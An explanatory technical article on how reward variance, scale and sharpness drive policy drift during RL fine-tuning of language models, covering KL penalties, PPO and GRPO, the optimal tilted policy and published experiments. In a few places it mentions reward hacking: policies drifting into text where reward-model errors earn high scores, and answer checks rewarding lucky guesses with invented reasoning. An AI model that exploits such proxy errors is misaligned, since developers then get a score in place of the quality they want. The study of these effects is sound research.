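# How the variance and sharpness of a reward signal drive policy drift in RL fine-tuning

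## Policies, rewards and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example responses. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring system grades them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning to fit chatbots to people's preferences and to make models better at mathematics and programming.

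A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to each prompt x. RL researchers call the model a policy. As training changes its weights, π moves away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model. This movement is called policy drift. Its size and speed depend heavily on how large the rewards (the scores given to responses) are, how much they vary, and how sharply they change between similar responses.

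### One training step

Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem. The policy writes four responses, and a rule scores the one correct response 1 and the others 0. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each score, because the raw score matters less than how the response compares with what the policy usually achieves on that prompt. Here the baseline is the average score, 0.25. The difference is the response's advantage, which is +0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each of the others.

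The optimizer then works out, for each response, which change in the weights would raise its log-probability. It multiplies that change by the advantage and adds up the results:

change in weights ∝ Σ A(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The update makes the correct response more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The updated policy then generates a new batch. Training usually repeats this for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Because the policy generates its own samples, a response it never produces has no direct effect on the update, however high its score would have been.

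### The objective

Left alone, this loop would chase the score wherever it led. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward over the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, multiplied by a coefficient β that the developer chooses. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over responses from the trained policy:

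KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If the trained policy always answered A, the divergence would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had instead given A a probability of 0.001, always answering A would produce a divergence of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, because making a response certain moves the policy further when that response was rare to begin with.

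The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them, so that the average runs over the reference policy's responses, changes the result in the example from 0.37 to 0.51 nats.

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs of its tokens (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*), so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response. For example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a small model to continue passages in a positive tone and steered it toward a KL of 8 nats per response. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so this is a third of a nat per token. Over a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, the same 8 nats would be 0.008 per token, while a third of a nat per token would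 add up to 333 nats.

β converts nats into units of reward. At β = 0.05, a drift of 8 nats costs 0.4 points of reward. That is a heavy charge if scores run from 0 to 1 and a trivial one if they run from −20 to 20. (The objective has an exact solution: the reference policy, reweighted by an exponential of the reward divided by β.) Nor does β alone settle where a real run ends up. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KLs, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL near a target.

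Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so implementations estimate the KL divergence from samples, and how they compute and use the estimate changes what the penalty does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions while training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and those runs were stable. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss function and differentiating it gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Several of those runs became unstable.

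A third version, common in GRPO (described below), puts a less noisy estimate of the KL in the loss. Training with it was stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments, although its gradient is not that of the objective above. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice, as in the A-or-B example, this gradient is that of the KL with the two policies swapped, and that training with it settles on a different policy. Two runs with the same reported β may therefore be restrained quite differently.

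### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several update steps on each batch of responses. For every token, it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, adds ratio clipping, which removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a set interval, for example 0.8 to 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage starts the batch at a probability of 0.10, raising it past 0.12 does not improve the clipped objective. But the limit resets with each batch. If ten batches in a row each raised the token's probability by the full 20%, it would go from 0.10 to 0.62, so ratio clipping slows drift away from the reference policy but does not cap it. PPO usually also trains a value function, or critic, a second network that predicts the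 reward still to come from each point in a response. This prediction serves as the baseline, so each token gets its own advantage.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes PPO's critic and instead computes a baseline from a group of responses that the policy samples for the same prompt. The version of GRPO in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) calculates a response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, a group with one correct response in four has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio clipping but normally puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas PPO for language models subtracts it from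 the reward.

### Where the reward comes from

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between responses to output a single number. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a rule. The rule Shah and colleagues describe extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and returns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The score can also come from a judge model, a language model that grades responses in place of human raters.

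All of these rewards are proxies for something broader that the developer wants. This is fairly obvious for reward models and judges. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is also true of rules, since a check of the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Checking whether training improved true quality requires a second measure, the gold reward. Human judgments are the natural choice but are expensive to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller proxy models on its labels, which made it possible to track both scores throughout training.

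### Scale, variance, margin and sharpness

The table gives four invented reward functions for one prompt, "What is the capital of Australia?", and a policy that produces only four responses.

| Response | Probability | Plain | Times ten | Flat | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.40 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, without the full stop | 0.30 | 1.9 | 19 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
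| "The capital is Sydney." | 0.29 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| "Bananas." | 0.01 | −1.0 | −10 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| *Reward variance* | | 0.84 | 84 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| *Margin, first response over "Sydney"* | | 2.0 | 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| *Margin, with over without full stop* | | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

All four functions rank the responses in the same order, so a benchmark that counts correctly ranked pairs would score them equally. However, they would train the policy quite differently.

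A reward's scale is the size of its units. Multiplying every score by ten gives the same reward in smaller units, but if β stays the same, the KL penalty weighs a tenth as much against it. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports very different output ranges among reward models trained under different settings, though its PPO runs worked well despite the variation. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because the baseline removes it and the differences between scores stay the same.

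Reward variance is the variance of the score over the responses that the policy samples for one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses, so it measures how well the reward separates the responses the policy is likely to write. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the variance by c², which explains the 84. "Plain" and "flat" have the same best response, the same worst response and the same gap between the two. But "flat" barely separates Canberra from Sydney, and its one big gap involves a response that comes up once in a hundred samples, so its variance is about a ninth as large. The variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward. If the policy answered "Bananas." half the time and otherwise kept the same proportions,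 the variance under "flat" would be above 2.

A margin is a property of a pair of responses and does not depend on how often the policy produces them. For example, "Canberra" scores 3 points higher than "Bananas" under both "plain" and "flat".

A reward is sharp when similar responses receive very different rewards. Under "sharp", deleting a full stop lowers the reward by 1.9 points, nearly as much as naming the wrong city, although the variance is close to that of "plain". A reward is also called sharp when a small change in the policy's weights produces a large change in expected reward. Sharpness is harder to define than the other terms because someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

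Reward variance is easy to confuse with the variance of the gradient estimate, which is the random error from computing an update on a few samples. Drawing more responses per prompt reduces the gradient variance but doesn't change the reward variance. Lambert explains that a baseline can also reduce the gradient variance without changing the average update. Razin and colleagues warn about this confusion in a footnote, since "variance" in most of the RL literature means the error in the gradient.

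Reward variance is also distinct from noise in the preference labels, which arises because people disagree about which response is better. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own picks of the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later project that supervised its raters more closely, reports that hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons and that the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This noise affects what a reward model learns, but a frozen model gives the same response the same score every time, so any errors it learned stay constant. Even a flawless answer-checker can produce high reward variance. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a 0-or-1 reward.

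### Why drift matters

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, often written by the reference policy or one close to it, and its scores are most reliable on similar text. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one reason for the KL penalty, along with keeping the text varied and coherent, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* repeats the point. As the policy drifts, it produces more text unlike the reward model's training data, and high scores on that text may reflect the reward model's errors rather than good writing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) accordingly treats KL as a budget, with true quality rising as KL increases up to some point and falling afterwards.

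Drift also harms performance outside the task. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier skills tracked the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models with an R² of 0.96. They put the starting model first in the KL, the reverse of the order used here.

Drift is not bad in itself. A policy at zero KL is identical to the reference policy and has learned nothing. Gao and colleagues note that some changes raise the KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding almost no KL. A model that switched from "cannot" to "can't" throughout would show drift, but few readers would care. Drift can also improve a model on tasks it was not trained on. In a navigation task that Lambert reports, RL raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8% on a form of instruction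 that was absent from training. Where a rule checks the answers, many developers now set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty.

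## How far a given reward pulls the policy

For each prompt, an exact formula gives the one policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Training would reach this policy if it ran to completion, so it is a useful baseline for judging real runs.

### The exact optimum

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Now define a new policy by multiplying each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

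π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of π_ref.

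When we compare two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by exp(margin/β), where the margin is the difference between their rewards. In the Australian example, the reference policy answered "Canberra" with a full stop 1.4 times as often as "Sydney", and the "plain" reward put a margin of 2 between them. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the ratio by e², or about 7.4, so "Canberra" becomes about 10 times as likely as "Sydney". Under the "times ten" reward, the margin is 20 and the factor is about 485 million. Errors in the reward are exponentiated too, so at β = 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes about 22,000 times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly scored one.

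Adding a constant a to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(a/β), so the optimum stays the same. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by c. Doubling both the rewards and β therefore leaves the optimum unchanged, and a value of β copied from another project means little unless the reward has the same scale. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a case where nobody can match the scales in advance. The method trains a student model on a reward derived from a teacher model, and the scale of that reward depends on the teacher's own unobservable reward, so no single KL coefficient suits every student-teacher pairing.

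### Variance, gain and drift

The formula also tells us how large the drift is. Averaging log(π*/π_ref) over the optimal policy gives KL = E*[r]/β − log Z, where E* is the average under π*. Both parts depend on the cumulants of the reward under the reference policy. The first cumulant is the mean μ and the second is the variance σ². The third, κ₃, is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when a few responses score far above the rest. As Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use in one of their proofs, log Z is the function that generates these cumulants:

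log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²) + κ₃/(6β³) + …

Its derivative with respect to 1/β is the expected reward at the optimum, so the gain over the reference policy is

gain = σ²/β + κ₃/(2β²) + …

and substituting both series into the expression for the KL gives

KL = σ²/(2β²) + κ₃/(3β³) + …

When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the first terms dominate. Drift is then proportional to the reward variance, and doubling the reward scale quadruples it. Eliminating β from the two first terms leaves

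gain ≈ σ · √(2 KL)

so twice the gain costs four times the drift. The third cumulant adds κ₃ · KL/(3σ²) to the right-hand side. Neither β nor the choice of units affects this trade-off, since rescaling the reward rescales the gain and σ equally. The reward scale only determines how far along the curve the optimum lies.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an exact version, in which the gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences between the two policies in each direction. If the rewards are normally distributed, each divergence is exactly σ²/(2β²) and the square-root relation is exact.

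When the reward is 0 or 1 and the success rate is p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), so the drift is about p(1 − p)/(2β²). Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) quote the same expression in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, from earlier work by Bae and colleagues. They put the reference policy first in the KL divergence, which doesn't change the leading term. They also show that standardizing the rewards changes that term to 1/(2β²) at every success rate.

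### Saturation and skew

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem half the time, a success earns 1 point, and β = 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by e, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.731. Its KL from the reference is 0.111 nats, close to the 0.125 given by the variance approximation. With 2 points for a success, the success rate rises to 0.881 and the KL to 0.328, while the approximation gives 0.5. With 10 points, the approximation gives 12.5 nats, but the true KL is 0.693.

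A bounded reward saturates in this way because the variance shrinks as the policy improves. The series uses the variance at the start of training, which is 0.25 here. At a success rate of 0.881, the variance of the same 0-or-1 score is only 0.105, so a further increase in scale raises the success rate by less. Once every response is correct, the success rate can't rise further. The optimum then has the reference policy's distribution over correct responses, and its KL is −ln p, here ln 2. The square-root relation is more accurate than the two series it comes from because their errors partly cancel. With 2 points for a success, it predicts a rise of 0.405 in the success rate, and the true rise is 0.381.

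The table repeats the calculation for success rates of 5% and 95%, with β = 1 throughout.

| Starting success rate | Points per success | Success rate at optimum | KL | Predicted from variance | Adding third cumulant | Largest possible KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.693 |
| 50% | 2 | 88.1% | 0.328 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 1 | 12.5% | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.038 | 2.996 |
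| 5% | 2 | 28.0% | 0.283 | 0.095 | 0.209 | 2.996 |
| 95% | 1 | 98.1% | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| 95% | 2 | 99.3% | 0.030 | 0.095 | −0.019 | 0.051 |

The hard problem and the easy one have the same reward variance, 0.0475, but with 2 points per success the hard one moves the policy nine times as far. As successes become more common, the variance grows on the hard problem and shrinks on the easy one, so the first term underestimates the drift on the hard problem and overestimates it on the easy one. The third cumulant corrects both errors in the right direction. At 2 points, however, it overcorrects for the easy problem and makes the predicted KL negative, which is impossible. The series approximates the drift only when rewards are weak.

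Variance due to a rare good response pulls the policy much further than variance due to a rare bad one, because making a rare response common takes a lot of KL and eliminating one takes very little. In the Australian example, the variance of the "flat" reward comes mostly from the rare "Bananas", and the actual drift at β = 1 is 0.011 nats, compared with the 0.045 nats predicted from the variance.

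### A ceiling for any policy

The square-root relation also exists as a strict limit, which holds for policies that are not optimal. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves it for sub-Gaussian rewards. A reward is sub-Gaussian if some number s satisfies log E[exp(λ(r − μ))] ≤ λ²s²/2 for every λ, with the average taken over the reference policy. This means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution of standard deviation s. For such rewards, every policy satisfies

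gain ≤ s · √(2 KL)

The identity above implies that no policy's penalized objective can exceed β log Z, so the gain is at most β · KL + s²/(2β). This holds for every positive β, and choosing the β that minimizes this bound proves the result. Mroueh points out that no training algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on the reference policy's rewards.

However, s is always at least as large as the standard deviation σ, and for skewed rewards it can be much larger. For the 5% problem with 2 points per success, σ√(2 KL) would allow the success rate to rise by 16 percentage points, but the optimum raises it by 23. Any score between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with s = 0.5, which gives a valid but loose limit of 38 percentage points. Using the measured standard deviation in the formula therefore gives too low a ceiling on hard problems.

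Mroueh's second version of the ceiling, for rewards with somewhat fatter tails, adds a term proportional to the KL, much as a positive third cumulant does. Heavy-tailed rewards, the subject of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), do not meet the tail condition of either version. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) subtracts the KL penalty from the sub-Gaussian ceiling and finds that the difference peaks at a KL of s²/(2β²), which has the same form as the leading term of the expansion.

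### How real runs compare

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close training comes to the best possible trade-off. For each prompt they sampled 10,000 responses from the untrained model, scored them, and computed the optimum's gain and KL at many values of β. This requires no training, and about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough. Small values of β are harder, since the exponential then puts most of the weight on a few high-scoring samples. (An estimate from n samples can never show a KL above ln n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000.)

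They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, trying many settings for each algorithm. On the safety task, the optimum gains 2.76 points of reward within 9.1 nats, while the best GRPO run gained 2.12 and the best PPO run 2.08. On summarization, the optimum gains 0.387 within 8.0 nats, compared with 0.282 for GRPO and 0.214 for PPO. The trained policies therefore achieved between 55% and 77% of the possible gain, and the rest of their drift added no reward. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the untrained model and keeps the highest-scoring one, came within about 2% of the optimum on both tasks. The theoretical limit is therefore probably reachable, though matching it at the high end took almost 10,000 samples per query.

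The formula is therefore more reliable as a lower bound on drift than as a prediction of it. A policy with a given reward gain has drifted at least as far as the optimal policy with the same gain, and usually further.

The optimum is also a poor forecast because many runs stop long before they reach it. In RLVR the penalty is often so weak that the optimum is nearly perfect accuracy. At β = 0.05, the lowest value in Shah and colleagues' main experiments, the optimum for a 0-or-1 reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 485 million. No model gets there in a few hundred steps, so the final success rate depends on the number and size of the updates and on what the model can learn. At β = 1, the highest value they tried, the optimum would raise a 50% success rate only to 73%. Shah and colleagues did find that performance fell as β rose.

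*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference policy can produce. The optimum also keeps the relative probabilities of those responses. When β is exactly zero, the formula no longer gives a unique answer, because every policy that always earns the top score is equally good. On the problem with a 50% success rate, the nearest such policy is 0.69 nats from the reference policy. A policy that always writes one particular correct solution, which the reference policy would produce once in a million samples, earns the same reward but is 13.8 nats away.

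*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists several projects that nevertheless got better results without the penalty. In the paper's own experiments on mathematics problems, lower β gave higher and more stable accuracy, though the reference was a sharpened version of the starting model. Extra drift does little harm to accuracy on checked answers, so these results do not show that the penalty is useless where the reward is easier to exploit.

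### Where the penalty goes

The derivation assumes that training follows the gradient of the objective, and whether it does depends on how the code applies the penalty. If the code subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, the average update is zero at the optimum, because every response then has the same penalized reward, β log Z, and therefore zero advantage. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a target. Within a group of responses to one prompt, a response's log-ratio should exceed the group average by its reward advantage divided by β. Weighting updates by the reward advantage alone sets no such target, so training keeps raising the probability of good responses however much it has already risen.

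The KL estimate that GRPO usually puts in the loss, k3, equals π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π). *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its gradient with that of the correct penalty. The correct penalty pulls on each sampled response in proportion to log(π/π_ref), while k3 in the loss pulls in proportion to 1 − π_ref/π. These nearly agree while the policies are close. But for a response that has become 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the correct pull is 4.6 and k3's is 0.99. For one that has become 100 times less likely, the figures are −4.6 and −99. So k3 only weakly resists large increases in a response's probability, and occasionally produces a very large push when the policy samples a response that has become much less likely.

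Using k3 in the loss also changes the optimal policy. For a single choice, where this amounts to penalizing the swapped KL, the optimum is proportional to π_ref/(m − r/β), where m is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. On the problem with a 50% success rate, at β = 1, it reaches 70.7%, compared with 73.1% for the exponential tilt. With 10 points per success, it leaves 4.8% of answers wrong, compared with 0.005% for the tilt. In theory this penalty is stricter, since it never lets a response disappear. But in a real run the policy rarely samples the responses that would trigger the strong pull, which probably explains why Liu and colleagues observed looser control with k3. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at β = 0.5, k3 allowed larger gaps from the reference probabilities than half the squared log-ratio, a loss that they prove has the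 correct gradient when the current policy generated the samples.

They also tested the plain log-ratio in the loss, and the training curves were almost identical to those without a penalty, whereas several of Shah and colleagues' runs became unstable. Both outcomes are consistent with a term that only adds noise, which can be too small to matter or large enough to destabilize training.

Shah and colleagues also tested k3 in the reward, which made training collapse partly or completely at every β they tried. Of the two stable options, the log-ratio in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its accuracy was higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. The penalty was most useful in asynchronous training, where samples come from an outdated copy of the policy. Runs without a penalty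 became unstable, but the same two options kept training stable at a β of only 0.005, even though neither has an exactly correct gradient on outdated samples.

The meaning of β also depends on whether the penalty is normalized along with the reward. Liu and colleagues describe PPO-style code that subtracts the penalty from the reward and then normalizes the result, which preserves the balance between the two. GRPO normalizes the reward alone and adds the penalty separately, so its β weighs the penalty against standardized rewards.

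### Adjusting β to reach a target

Since only the ratio of reward to β matters, a developer can set a target drift and let the training code adjust β to reach it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that maximizing reward under a fixed KL budget is equivalent to maximizing reward with a KL penalty at some β. If the rewards grow tenfold, a controller that holds the KL at the same target will raise β by the same factor, and the optimal policy will not change.

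*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the rule for adjusting β, following Ziegler and colleagues. The controller computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, and limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 plus a gain, typically 0.2, times that error. Each adjustment changes β by at most 4%, which avoids sudden swings but makes the controller slow. If the rewards are ten times larger than the initial β allows for, β needs at least 59 adjustments to grow tenfold, and the policy can overshoot its KL target in the meantime. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model for visual reasoning, uses a controller that also responds to accumulated error and to the error's rate of change. It aims for a KL of 0.15 nats per token, within a band from 0.10 to 0.20.

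Some controllers limit how far the policy moves in each update rather than its total drift. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* includes one that measures the KL between the policies before and after an update. It doubles β when this KL exceeds 1.5 times its target and halves β when the KL falls below the target divided by 1.5. This rule performed worse than ratio clipping in the paper's experiments. *LoGRA* (2026) also sets a KL budget per update but rescales the update directly. The predicted KL grows with the square of the update's size, so an update with a predicted KL of four times the budget is cut in half.

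A target KL has to suit the reward. On a prompt that the reference policy solves half the time, the optimal policy is at most 0.69 nats from the reference. If the target is 8 nats, the controller will keep lowering β to reach it, but drift beyond 0.69 nats will not increase the reward.

The controller also corrects only the overall scale. It sets one β for all prompts, normally based on the average KL, so differences between prompts remain. If the rewards on one prompt have four times the variance of those on another, the optimal policy drifts roughly four times as far in KL on the first prompt, whatever the target.

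## How fast the policy moves

Most runs stop well before they reach the exponential tilt. How far a policy moves in a given number of steps depends on the gradient, which reward variance also limits.

### The gradient as a covariance

A policy-gradient update multiplies each response's advantage by the vector ∇ log π(y|x), which averages to zero over the policy's own responses because probabilities always add up to 1. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore a covariance:

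∇E[r] = E[(r − μ) · ∇ log π(y|x)] = Cov(r, ∇ log π(y|x))

Here μ is the mean reward under the current policy. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which gives a limit on the length of the gradient:

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ σ · √(E‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²)

If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, σ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible.

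The second factor depends on the network. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate token, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Let J be the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix describing how the logits change with the weights, and let L be the response length in tokens. Each token adds at most J² to the expected squared norm of ∇ log π, and the cross terms between tokens average to zero. So the gradient's norm is at most σ · J · √L.

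Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a related bound for rewards between −1 and 1:

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ 6 · L · J · σ^(2/3)

Their bound is looser, since σ is at most 1 for such rewards. Cutting σ by a factor of 1,000 lowers their bound by a factor of 100 and the direct bound by a factor of 1,000. They also show that their bound applies to PPO at the start of each batch, when the policy is still the one that generated the responses.

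Low reward variance can make RL much slower than supervised fine-tuning, as a model with a single weight θ shows. Suppose θ is the log-odds of a correct answer, so the success rate is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and a correct answer earns 1 point. The gradient of the expected reward is then p(1 − p), which is also the reward variance. The variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.001 at 0.1%. If the optimizer follows this gradient continuously, reaching 50% takes 13 units of time from a starting rate of 10%, 108 from 1% and 1,013 from 0.1%. Supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the log-probability of a known correct answer, takes 3.1, 5.6 and 7.9 units from the same starting rates. Razin and colleagues prove a similar contrast for linear models on inputs with no features in common. In their result, RL time grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation, and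 supervised training time grows no faster than log(1/σ).

### Why a higher learning rate didn't help

Razin and colleagues looked for this effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They trained two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, using PPO and Adam. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance under the starting model even though their average reward was low. NarrativeQA, for example, contains questions about passages, but the starting model often continued the passage instead of answering. Nearly all its responses to such a prompt earned the same low score.

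RL changed average reward less on prompts with low initial reward variance than on other prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for RL and 0.05 for supervised training. On ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in a sentence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. Both were 0.72 on a dataset of film reviews, where most low-variance prompts already scored well, which left little room for improvement. RL also did worse relative to supervised training on datasets with more low-variance prompts.

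These correlations could also arise because the policy rarely samples a good response, which makes the gradient estimates poor. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues trained classifiers with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first taught each network to spread its probability over several labels per input, then rewarded only one label. For some inputs, that label was not among those the network had learned. RL still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

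Raising the learning rate to move the policy faster lowered the training reward on NarrativeQA. The default rate of 0.000002 gave a reward of 0.101, while rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039. The learning rate multiplies the update from the whole batch, so a prompt that contributes a thousandth as much as another does so at any learning rate. A rate high enough to move the policy on the weaker prompt makes the steps from the stronger one far too large. Raising the sampling temperature or adding a bonus for randomness didn't improve the training reward either.

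A supervised phase before RL raised the training reward to 0.537. It can be short: with 40% of the usual supervised steps on 1% of the prompts, RL reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase. Supervised training gives the policy some better responses to sample, and the reward can then distinguish these from the rest. The models in these experiments were small, and none of the rewards came from human preferences, so the exact figures may not carry over to RLHF. (Many RLVR projects deal with the problem by filtering out prompts with no reward variance.)

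### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A small initial gradient would matter less if it grew quickly once training began. A later paper by Razin and colleagues, from 2025, shows that it doesn't. When reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is therefore at least

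C · (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is the training reward's variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the desired gain, β, the response length and the Jacobian. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy, since both can change only as fast as the policy does. It is only a lower bound on the time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

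The "flat" reward in the Australian example has a mild form of this problem. Benchmarks that count correctly ranked pairs don't detect it. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect rankings can make learning arbitrarily slow, while one that misranks almost every pair can make learning fast if it scores one good response much higher than the rest. The time needed is then at most proportional to 1 divided by that response's initial probability. The proof assumes a tabular policy, in which every response has its own adjustable logit. Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

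They tested this on the language model Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of preference data and made a sixth by compressing the gold reward so that it kept every ranking but barely separated the responses. After they normalized the rewards to a common scale, the reward variance ranged from 0.111 for the compressed model to 0.630. The table shows how the reward models' properties correlated with progress after one epoch (one pass through the training prompts).

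| Property of the reward model | Correlation with proxy gain | Correlation with gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on responses from the preference dataset | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The compressed model, despite its perfect accuracy, raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. Even training on the gold reward, which had a variance of 0.256, raised it more slowly in the first couple of epochs than training on one of the proxies. That proxy's lead may not last, because the gold reward levels off sooner when training on a proxy and can eventually fall.

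With only six reward models, the correlation of 0.834 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.98 under the usual assumptions. Among the five trained models, accuracy on the policy's own responses also rose with variance, from 0.587 to 0.660, so only the compressed model clearly separates accuracy from variance. The negative correlations for accuracy also depend heavily on that model, and Razin and colleagues caution that other sets of reward models can behave differently. Because they put all the rewards on a common scale, the experiment compares how well the rewards separate responses and does not test the effect of multiplying one reward by a constant.

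### Speed and efficiency

A reward that moves the policy quickly may not move it in a useful direction. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually produced policies with a lower KL at the same gold reward, so less of the drift was wasted.

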